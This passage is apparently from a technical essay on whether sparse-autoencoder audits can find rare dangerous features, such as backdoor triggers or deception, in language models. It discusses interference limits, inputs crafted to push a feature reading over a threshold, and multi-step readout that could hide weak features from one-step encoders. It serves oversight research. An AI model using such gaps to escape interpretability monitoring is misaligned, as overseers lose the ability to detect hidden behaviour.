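2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed $\epsilon/k$. The same holds for the smaller table formed by any group of $m/(4k+1)$ features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes noticeably.
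3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every large group of points contains at least one line, and Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, implies that the graph has many lines in total. Some feature's reading must then receive noticeable interference from at least $2k$ others.
4. At least $k$ of these $2k$ features push the reading in the same direction. If exactly those $k$ are active, their interference adds up to more than $\epsilon$, which contradicts the requirement.

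The proof applies only when $m$ is large compared with $k$. For $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = \tfrac12$, the network must have more than about 20 million features. A second version, for features that are either on or off, requires only $m > k^2$, which means more than 10,000 features for the same $k$. It also shows that the growth is still near-quadratic after adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear reading.

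This is consistent with the earlier example, where a ReLU helped a great deal in reading two features that share one dimension in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reading there explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU explains nearly all of it once they are rare enough. But they average over inputs, and the two features are almost never active together. Garg and colleagues require the reading to work for every combination of features, including when both are active, and the ReLU fails in that case too.

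The worst case in their proof may never occur in real text. It consists of $k$ features whose interference with one reading all has the same sign, and ordinary text has no reason to activate exactly those. Vompa therefore fixes a set of $k$ active features in advance, draws all the directions at random, and asks how likely it is that every reading is within $\epsilon$ of the true strength. Ignoring other sources of noise, the chance of failure is at most $\delta$ if

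$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to $k$, even though the reading is linear. The result assumes that feature strengths are at most 1 and do not depend on the directions. With 100 active features out of a million, an error of at most ½ and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. This is far below the 2.2 million needed to cover every combination, but almost four times the number in the running example.

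Most of the shortfall comes from requiring all million readings to be accurate at once, but Premise 2 concerns only one feature. For a single reading, Vompa's argument gives about 4,200 dimensions, close to the 4,096 in the example. A layer can therefore be too crowded for accurate linear readings of all its features and still support a reliable reading of the one that matters.

### When inputs make interference add up

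Vompa's guarantee applies when the active features are chosen before the directions are drawn. Someone who already knows the directions can choose features whose interference all has the same sign. In the running example, suppose the layer has a million features with random directions. The 100 features that overlap most with the dangerous direction would have an average overlap of about 0.062. A text that activated exactly these 100 at strength 1 would produce a reading of about 6.2 without the dangerous feature, more than seven times the threshold. About a dozen of them would be enough to reach the threshold if the rest of the interference cancelled out.

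Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this mechanism may explain why tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool a classifier. The attacker raises many interfering features slightly, so that each adds almost nothing to the target reading but their sum exceeds the threshold. They write that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only under random conditions, which is true of guarantees like Vompa's, but restricted isometry covers every combination of up to $k$ features, including the worst one. An attacker can get around even that guarantee by slightly activating more than $k$ features.

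To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced their superposition. In ResNet18 image classifiers, they could not measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy. More robust classifiers had lower error at the same sparsity, which fits their account, although robust training could also have made the activations easier to reconstruct for reasons other than reduced superposition.

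For premise 2, this means a reading can be reliable on ordinary text and still fail on text that someone has designed. A person who knew the directions might set off a dangerous behaviour without its trigger, or block it when the trigger is present. An attacker could also surround the trigger with text whose interference raises the reading, so that a feature below the strengths in the table still exceeds the threshold. But an attacker can't activate 100 features of their choice as freely as the calculation assumes, because language models take words as input and words activate features in particular combinations. Gorton and Lewis also did not test language models.

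### A model that reads in several steps

The strongest objection to the threshold calculation is that a transformer has many layers, so it need not rely on a single linear reading. Each layer can refine the estimates of earlier layers. Vompa argues that language models could therefore use features packed too densely for an ordinary SAE's one-step encoder to read.

A standard algorithm for sparse recovery, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), shows how this could work. It keeps an estimate $\hat f$ of all the feature strengths and repeatedly updates it:

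$$\hat f \leftarrow S\big(\hat f + \eta\, W^\top (h - W\hat f)\big)$$

The term $h - W\hat f$ is the part of the activation vector that the current estimate does not explain. The algorithm reads every feature from this remainder, multiplies the readings by a step size $\eta$, and adds them to the estimate. It then applies the function $S$, which moves every entry towards zero and sets small entries to exactly zero. The estimate starts at $\hat f = 0$, so the first step is an ordinary linear reading with a threshold. In later steps, the algorithm has already subtracted the features it has found, so they interfere less with the others.

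In the running example, suppose the model has removed 90% of the squared length contributed by the ordinary features. The standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.156 to 0.049, and the threshold for a feature that fires once in ten million tokens falls from 0.81 to 0.26. The model could then detect a feature of strength 0.3 more often than not. In a one-step reading, interference alone exceeds 0.3 on about 2.7% of tokens, so an auditor whose encoder used 0.3 as its threshold would see about 270,000 false alarms for every time the feature fired. Interference would therefore hide a feature this weak from a one-step encoder, even one with the right direction, while the model could still use it.

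Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, prove that transformers can do this kind of calculation. In the task they study, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the input's entries plus noise. Only a few of the weights are non-zero, and the transformer has to infer them to predict the output for a new input. They construct a transformer that runs a learned variant of ISTA, whose error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer. In their experiments, trained transformers did much better than traditional iterative algorithms and about as well as learned algorithms built for one fixed set of measurements.

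This proves that the capacity exists, but on a different task from the one a language model would face with its own features. In the experiments, the numbers that play the role of the directions appear in the prompt. A language model would have to store its feature directions in its weights and clean up its own activations. Liu and colleagues did not study whether any language model does this, let alone for a dangerous feature. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative and says it is unknown how much language models use such methods. Shi and colleagues add more generally that a construction shows what some set of weights could do, and that finding out what a trained model learned requires experiments on that model.

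Layer size is another reason for doubt. A full step of ISTA reads every feature, but Garg and colleagues observe that a layer takes only as many linear readings as it has neurons. A layer with 16,000 neurons could not separately estimate a million features. It could still subtract a few thousand of the most common or strongest ones, which cause most of the interference. This would help the model read every feature it uses, so training might produce this subtraction even if no single rare feature were important enough to justify it.

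Cowsik and colleagues give another reason to take this possibility seriously. They show that in their setting, any reader that treats each feature separately after one linear step leaves some error, and errors tend to build up over a long computation. They conclude that networks must avoid this problem somehow. A network might work on overlapping features without separating them, separate them over several layers, correct errors as it goes, or keep its computations simple. Separating features over several layers or correcting errors could let a model use weaker features than one linear reading can find, but a model that keeps its computations simple might need to do neither.

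### Encoders that work in several steps

Auditors can use multi-step methods too. Costa and colleagues replaced an SAE's usual one-step encoder with matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE starts with the whole activation vector, picks the latent that fits it best, subtracts that latent's contribution, then repeats this with what remains. The ideal number of steps equals the number of active features, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

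Vompa introduces an alternative called IHT-SAE, after iterative hard thresholding. It starts from a one-step estimate, then repeatedly adjusts all the latents together to account for the unexplained remainder, keeping only a fixed number of the largest each time. So the number of steps no longer depends on the number of active features. On artificial data with 1,024 known features in 128 dimensions, IHT-SAE recovered active features beyond the limit of a single linear reading.

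The results for a real language model were mixed. Vompa trained several SAEs on one layer of Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents per token, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation vector. The loss rose by 0.100 with a one-step encoder and by 0.041 with MP-SAE. With IHT-SAE, it rose by 0.098 at four steps and by 0.132 at sixteen. Vompa attributes MP-SAE's advantage to the few very strong activations in language models, which MP-SAE can subtract before encoding weaker ones.

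The same property should help find a weak dangerous feature behind strong ordinary ones. Vompa's measurements on Qwen3-4B do not test this, because they average over all tokens of simple children's stories, and a feature that fires once in ten million tokens would barely affect the averages. Multi-step encoders also subtract and search only along directions already in their dictionary. They could let an auditor read a dangerous feature as well as the model can, but only if the dictionary has learned that feature's direction.

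## Why a learned dictionary may leave out a rare feature

Premise 3 concerns whether a dictionary learns the dangerous feature's direction in the first place.

### Knowing the directions and learning them

Sparse recovery does not depend on how often a feature fires. Restricted isometry covers every combination of up to $k$ features, so a reader who knows the directions can recover a feature the first time it fires. Dictionary learning has to estimate those directions by finding one matrix $W$ that explains many activation vectors with few active features each. If a feature never fires in the training text, its column of $W$ could be any direction without changing the fit. If it fires a few times, only those few vectors contain information about its direction.

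The word "sparse" can obscure this difference. It can mean that few features are active at once, which reduces interference and helps recovery and learning. It can also mean that a particular feature rarely fires, which leaves fewer examples to learn it from. The two kinds of sparsity occur together in models where all features are equally rare, but not in the running example.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE with enough latents can recover every feature if the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions overlap positively. The proof assumes that all features are equally rare, and in the limit it studies, hardly any input has more than one active feature. It also analyzes the SAE that minimizes the expected loss, so the number of training examples does not affect the result. The result therefore does not show that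 rarer features are easier to learn.

### Common features first

Even with unlimited training text, an SAE has a limited number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model which features get them. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular directions. This cannot be literally true of a layer in superposition, but it makes the expected loss a simple sum over features:

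$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the firing rate of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE uses for it, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss it causes when it is active, and $N$ is the total number of latents.

In the simplest case, every feature has strength 1 when active. An active feature with no latent adds 1 to the squared error. One latent removes this error but adds a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and further latents bring no benefit. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, its first latent lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the loss of an SAE with $N$ latents is lowest when each of the $N$ most frequent features has one latent and the rest have none.

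Suppose the firing rate falls as a power of a feature's rank, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The loss that further latents could still remove comes from all the features without one:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; \int_N^\infty x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx \;=\; \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

In this model, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Researchers see the loss of real SAEs fall as a power of their width. This fits the model but does not confirm it, because other models also predict a power law.

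The dangerous feature's rank would depend heavily on $\alpha$. Suppose a few features are active on every token, the rates of the others fall by this power law, and 100 features are active on an average token. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens then ranks about 1.5 millionth with $\alpha = 0.5$, which Michaud and colleagues use in a simulation, and about 23 millionth with $\alpha = 0.07$, the lowest value they infer from how the loss of language models falls with model size. For a feature that fires once in a billion tokens, the ranks are about 33 million and 1.7 billion, respectively. The largest Sonnet dictionary had 34 million latents, about 12 million of them alive.

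Michaud and colleagues call such estimates of $\alpha$ speculative. They also infer values of 0.5 to 0.7 from two dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The firing rates of latents fall as rank to the power −0.57 in one dictionary and −0.74 in the other. But in their own formula this exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative.

Strength matters as well as frequency. Under the SAE loss defined earlier, the best activity for a latent that represents a feature of strength $f$ is the $z$ that minimises $(f-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is $f - \lambda/2$. Compared with leaving the feature out, this saves

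$$\left(f - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

each time the feature fires. When $\lambda$ is small, a feature that is ten times stronger can therefore be about a hundred times rarer and still earn a latent. However, a model has no need to make its rare features that strong. In the earlier table, the square of the required strength only about triples while the firing rate falls by a factor of ten million.

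### Features that use many latents

Some features vary along more than one dimension, and an SAE may use many latents to represent one such feature. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent fired on a large part of the circle when there were four latents, but only on a short arc when there were 24, and the total loss was slightly lower with 24. Adding latents continued to reduce the loss until there were dozens.

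To see what this could do to rare features, suppose that every feature has the loss curve $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, so $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be the same for every feature. It follows that

$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \;\propto\; i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most latents go to the most frequent features, and this number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

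A single curved feature can take up so many latents that a dictionary leaves out rare features. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues gave only the most frequent feature a gradual loss curve and set $\alpha = 0.5$. A dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. This outcome is consistent with $\beta = 0.05$. If the most frequent feature has rate 1, its 97-millionth latent still reduces the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and the first latent for the three-millionth feature would reduce it by about the same amount.

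Michaud and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice. All the points on their circle are equally far from its centre, whereas real features fire at varying strengths. When they varied the distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They also searched Gemma Scope for the many nearly identical latent directions they would expect if an SAE had divided a curve finely. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent, but in the one SAE they examined further, all of these latents were dead. They leave the question open because nobody knows the shapes of the features in real networks.

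### Learning from a few hundred examples

Suppose the SAE does have a latent to spare. Four billion tokens of ordinary text contain about

$$4 \times 10^9 \times 10^{-7} = 400$$

firings of the dangerous feature, and only four of a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens. Some research SAEs train on much less text. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one for Llama 3.1 8B on about 120 million tokens, which would contain the dangerous feature about 12 times.

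Four hundred examples would be enough to estimate the feature's direction well if the auditor knew which tokens they were on. The auditor could average the activation vectors on those tokens and subtract the average over all text. This would leave the feature's direction plus a remainder from the ordinary features, with a squared length of about 100/400 = 0.25. The result would have a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the true direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With four examples, the similarity would be about 0.2.

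An SAE has no such labels. Its loss updates a latent's direction only on tokens where the latent fires. Over four billion tokens, a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand fires 400,000 times, and the dangerous feature can be present on at most 400 of those tokens, or 0.1%. Unless the latent starts close to the dangerous direction, other features will determine its final direction.

Mathematical results do not settle whether 400 examples are enough. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, study two classical algorithms that alternate between estimating strengths with the directions fixed and updating directions with the strengths fixed. They describe their theorem as the first that allows some features to be much more frequent than others. If $p_{\min}$ is the firing rate of the rarest feature, the number of samples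 that guarantees convergence grows at worst as

$$p_{\min}^{-3}$$

so a feature that is ten times rarer may need a thousand times as much data. For the dangerous feature, this factor alone is $10^{21}$. But this is an amount of data that suffices, and much less might do. At the other extreme, the feature has to fire at least once, which takes about $10^7$ tokens. Four billion tokens lie in the wide gap between these numbers.

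The theorem also requires each initial direction to be fairly close to a true one, or at least to point clearly towards only one feature. An auditor has no such starting point for a feature that nobody has found. Other guarantees avoid the problem of rare features by assumption. In *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013), for example, the random model controls how many samples contain each feature.

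Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for training an SAE in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. In experiments on artificial data, they find that a latent learns a feature reliably when it fires about as often as the feature occurs. They therefore divide the latents into groups with different target firing rates and adjust each latent's constant $b_i$ towards its target. The guarantee requires every feature to occur nearly as often as the most frequent one, so it does not cover a rarely active dangerous feature.

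The practical version of the method sets target firing rates for latents from 10% down to 0.01%, and even the lowest is a thousand times the dangerous feature's rate. By Chen and colleagues' formula, latents can learn a feature with firing rate $p$ in $d$ dimensions if they fire at rates up to about $\min(\sqrt{p},\, dp)$. That limit is roughly 0.03% in the running example, so the lowest target is within it. But they derive the limit for features of similar frequency, so it doesn't show that a latent could learn a feature responsible for only 0.1% of its firings while much more common features cause the rest.

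*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows that activation vectors determine the feature directions under strong conditions. Suppose that each activation vector combines at most $K$ features, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary of the same size describes all the vectors exactly with at most $K$ active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active latents for some vectors. If $K$ is 100, a feature that fires 400 times cannot appear in every combination with 99 others, so the theorem does not guarantee that the vectors determine its direction.

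Peng and colleagues also consider dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. If a dictionary has $m$ latents and its expected loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, it must include feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In other words, the feature has to be more common than all the features beyond the $m$-th put together, by some factor. If it is much rarer than that, leaving it out barely changes the loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to $m^{1/3}$. For 34 million latents, this is about 320 times an unknown constant.

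In simulations, dictionaries contain far more features than this, and Peng and colleagues believe that a stronger theorem is possible. They also tested whether dictionaries acquire features in order of frequency, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, and frequent features were more likely to persist. This supports the allocation model's ordering for common features but provides little evidence about the rarest ones.

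### Failures that more data does not cure

An SAE can miss a feature even if its training text has plenty of examples. Tang and colleagues show that if an SAE has more latents than there are features, many dictionaries can reach zero reconstruction error, and some contain none of the true directions. They also tested SAEs with 16,000 latents on artificial 768-dimensional data with 1,000 features, each active on about 1% of inputs. The type of SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active matched only about 85% of the true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and the ordinary ReLU type matched none that closely.

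Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best dictionary. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular, equally common features and two latents. One latent fires for both features, and its decoder direction points halfway between them. The other latent is dead, and the reconstruction error doesn't update it. No small change to the active latent's encoder direction alone, or to its decoder direction alone, reduces the error. If one feature were a million times rarer, the best decoder direction for the same encoder would lie almost exactly along the common feature, and the latent would look to an auditor like a clean latent for that feature.

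Even when a dictionary contains the right direction for a feature, the feature's latent can fire too weakly or not at all. Cui and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activation vector contains only the difference, so the SAE's latent for the stronger feature is 0.2 and its latent for the weaker one is zero, yet the reconstruction is perfect. They call the reduced value feature shrinking and the complete loss feature vanishing. In another of their examples, three features are active along arrows 120° apart, like those described earlier, but only one has a nonzero latent after the ReLU.

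These examples depend on large overlaps between a few directions. In the running example, interference typically changes a reading by about 0.16, too little to cancel a feature of strength 1. Only a strong feature in a nearly opposite direction, or many unfavourable overlaps at once, would cancel the dangerous feature. Even then, the auditor could still find its direction in the dictionary. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) proves more generally that, except under special conditions, finding a feature's direction does not ensure that a latent fires when the feature does, or the reverse.

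The sparsity penalty causes a different failure, called **absorption**, when one feature is active only in the presence of another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a latent that fired on words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The latent for "short" had absorbed part of the direction for "starts with S", so one active latent could represent both features. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

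Here the specific latent absorbs the general feature, so absorption makes the common latents less reliable rather than removing a rare feature from the dictionary. A latent for deception could fail to fire on exactly the tokens where a latent for an unusual kind of deception fires. An auditor who monitored only the general latent would miss those cases. Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity can solve the problem. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their dictionaries, the latent for words starting with "a" got worse as width increased but recovered at the largest widths, and the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones.

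If a rare feature has no latent of its own, part of it may end up in the latent of a more common feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this effect, called hedging, happens when an SAE has too few latents and the features are correlated. In one test, a single latent had to represent a common feature and a second feature that was active 20% of the times the common one fired. The latent's direction contained the second feature at about a quarter of the first's weight. In SAEs for two language models, adding latents reduced this mixing but did not eliminate it, even at a width of 65,536.

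One might hope that such mixtures would reveal a missing feature, but a rare one leaves almost no trace. Suppose the second feature is present on a small fraction $q$ of the first one's firings, and both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. When the first feature is active, the average products of the two strengths are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & q \\ q & q \end{pmatrix}$$

With no sparsity penalty, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of this matrix, in which the second feature has a weight of about $q$ relative to the first. For $q = 0.2$ the exact value is 0.24, which matches the experiment. If the dangerous feature fires once in ten million tokens, and only together with a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, then $q$ is 0.0001, which is far too small for an auditor to notice. In experiments where the features fired independently, the latent did not mix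 them. The missing feature's average went into the SAE's fixed offset instead, where the dangerous feature would contribute a ten-millionth of its strength.

Features can also merge, sharing a latent on more equal terms. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that merging several features into one latent, or splitting one feature across several, can lower the expected loss, so better optimisation or more text would not prevent merging.

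In one of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries with 4,096 latents, a single latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films. If a rare trigger shared a latent with more common features, an auditor who read a sample of the texts that activate the latent would probably see only the common ones. The dictionary with 131,072 latents has separate latents for these meanings, so an auditor can separate at least some merged features by training a wider dictionary.

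## How dictionary size relates to the rarest concept found

Researchers can identify which rare concepts a dictionary leaves out if they can count how often the concepts occur. Templeton and colleagues did this for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and found a simple relationship between the number of alive latents and how rare a concept can be and still have a latent.

### The measurement in Claude 3 Sonnet

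Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and some names were much rarer than others. To look for a concept in a dictionary, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt containing the name and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent fires on. A human rater counted the concept as present if an explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

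The researchers estimated how common each concept was by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data for its name with a space on either side. Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it mentions rarely or never did not. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

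| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The threshold was similar in all four categories. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. The shared curve rises gradually, so some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it have one.

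Some of the additional latents split existing concepts and others cover new ones. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, which are more specific. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest covers only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many of them.

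### What a dangerous feature would require

By this rule, a dictionary needs about ten million alive latents to include the dangerous feature in the running example, which fires once in ten million tokens. That is within the range Templeton and colleagues measured, and their largest dictionary would have a slightly better than even chance of including the feature. The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues gives a range of 1.5 million to 23 million, which also contains this estimate. To get ten million alive latents, the auditor would have to train about 29 million if 65% were dead, but only about 11 million if 7% were dead, as in the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier.

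An SAE would need about a billion alive latents to have one for a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens, over 80 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, each latent has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights, so an SAE with a billion latents would have about 8 trillion weights.

The training text has to grow too. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the data needed to learn $N$ features is proportional to $N$. If 400 examples were enough, the dangerous feature would require 4 billion tokens and the rarer trigger 400 billion. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so finding a feature that is a hundred times rarer takes ten thousand times as much compute.

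Templeton and colleagues chose the training length of their largest SAE to minimize loss for a fixed computing budget. As the budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. If that trend continued, wider SAEs trained this way would see fewer examples of each of their rarest features.

Repeating a smaller text would not fully replace new text. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of unique activations and the total number of training presentations as separate variables because repetition has diminishing returns. For a rare feature, showing 40 examples ten times each gives the SAE only 40 different backgrounds of ordinary features to average out, instead of the 400 it would get from 400 different examples.

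Widening a dictionary without adding data can leave most of the new latents unused. *ELROND* (2026), which studies image-generation models, trained SAEs of different widths on the same 50,000 gradient vectors. As the width grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number of alive latents (those active on at least one input) grew only from 1,497 to 9,228. The dataset is small and unusual, but the result illustrates why the rule uses the number of alive latents rather than the total width.

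Many recent research dictionaries are far too small to reach the dangerous feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses widths of 16,384 and 65,536 with up to 500 million tokens. By the rule, even 65,536 alive latents reach only concepts that occur about once in 65,000 tokens, which is 150 times as often as the dangerous feature. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses up to about 524,000 latents, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses up to about a million. All are well below the 34 million reached in 2024.

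### How far to trust the rule

None of these newer studies repeats the measurement, so the rule comes from three dictionaries for one layer of one model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) contains a small sign of the same effect. It trained SAEs on image data that included labelled photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for this concept showed them. The paper attributes the failure to rarity, but this is a single example.

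The rule also depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common features to rare ones. In the simplest version of the allocation model, the rarest feature in a dictionary with $N$ latents is the $N$-th most frequent one, which need not fire once in $N$ tokens. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule may be related to Zipf's law, by which the $n$-th most common item in a population is about $1/n$ as common as the first. Dictionaries for a model whose features followed a different distribution would have a different threshold. This dependence matters most for the billion-latent estimate, which extends the rule far beyond the largest dictionary measured.

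A word's frequency also differs from a feature's firing rate. Many Sonnet latents respond to a concept in several languages, and some fire on descriptions that never name it. The search also missed names followed by a comma or a full stop. A latent for a city may therefore fire much more often than the search found the city's name. If it fired ten times as often, a feature that fires once in ten million tokens would be comparable to a word the search found once in a hundred million, and by the rule, finding that feature would take about a hundred million alive latents. For a few words, the search instead overcounted the concept. The count for the element lead, for example, includes every use of the verb.

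The concepts measured were all concrete things with names. A password is similar, because an auditor could count how often it occurs. But searching for a word can't measure how often a model represents that it is misleading its overseers.

The measurement also doesn't show why an element is missing from the SAE. Sonnet may have had a separate feature for it that the SAE failed to learn, or it may have represented the element by combining more common features, as it might for the San Francisco cafés. A wider SAE might also add a latent for a combination that has no separate feature in the model.

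Concepts that were rare in the SAEs' training text were also rare in Sonnet's training text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of the two frequencies matters. The two may differ completely for a poisoned model. A trigger might occur 250 times in the model's training text and never in the text the auditor uses to train an SAE. The SAE could not then find a feature that recognised only the full trigger, however many latents it had.

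### Recovery when the true features are known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating artificial activation vectors from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space. An average of 20 features were active per input. They fired independently, at rates from about one in 16 inputs to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The researchers then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, enough for each feature to have its own.

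The SAE type that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input recovered 43% of the features. The other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. All four types recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features.

This allows a rough comparison with Sonnet. If all 3,200 latents were alive, the rule would put the threshold at one in 3,200, and about 54% of the features fire more often than that. The best SAE came fairly close, finding 43%. If those were exactly the most frequent features, its threshold would have been about one in 1,100. For the other three SAEs, the threshold would have been about one in 35, roughly 90 times the frequency the rule predicts.

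However, rarity was not the only difficulty. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature fire equally often, once in 160 inputs, the fixed-number type recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but one of the other types closely matched only three. By the earlier formula, the interference in these data has a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 0.156 in the running example, so the three types that did badly might do better on a less crowded layer. Still, having enough latents for every feature does not ensure that an SAE finds them.

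*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used artificial data that was more realistic in other ways. It had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features fired together more often than chance, and many were arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature for a breed of dog could fire only if the feature for dogs also fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for language models to always have fewer latents than there are true features.

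They scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature does. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Linear classifiers could therefore recover much of the information the SAEs missed, and the difficulty was learning how to extract it without labels.

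The benchmark provides little evidence about very rare features. Its lowest base firing rate is one in 2,000 samples, and a feature at that rate fires about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also do not report how recovery varies with frequency. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary. This is plausible, but Chanin does not test it.

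The benchmark shows that the Sonnet rule cannot hold for every distribution of frequencies. With 4,096 alive latents, the rule gives a threshold of one in 4,096, which is below the lowest base rate, so the dictionary would have to include most of the 16,384 features. That is impossible if each feature needs its own latent.

### Finding rare concepts with a smaller dictionary

An auditor can make a feature less rare by choosing text in which it occurs more often. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this for physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and gathered 13.9 million tokens of similar passages from a general collection of web text. They then continued training an existing 16,384-latent SAE on this selection. To measure coverage, they checked which words each latent most directly makes more likely in the model's output. The specialised SAE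 covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further on the whole web collection.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. If $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on token $i$ in a batch of $n$ tokens, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

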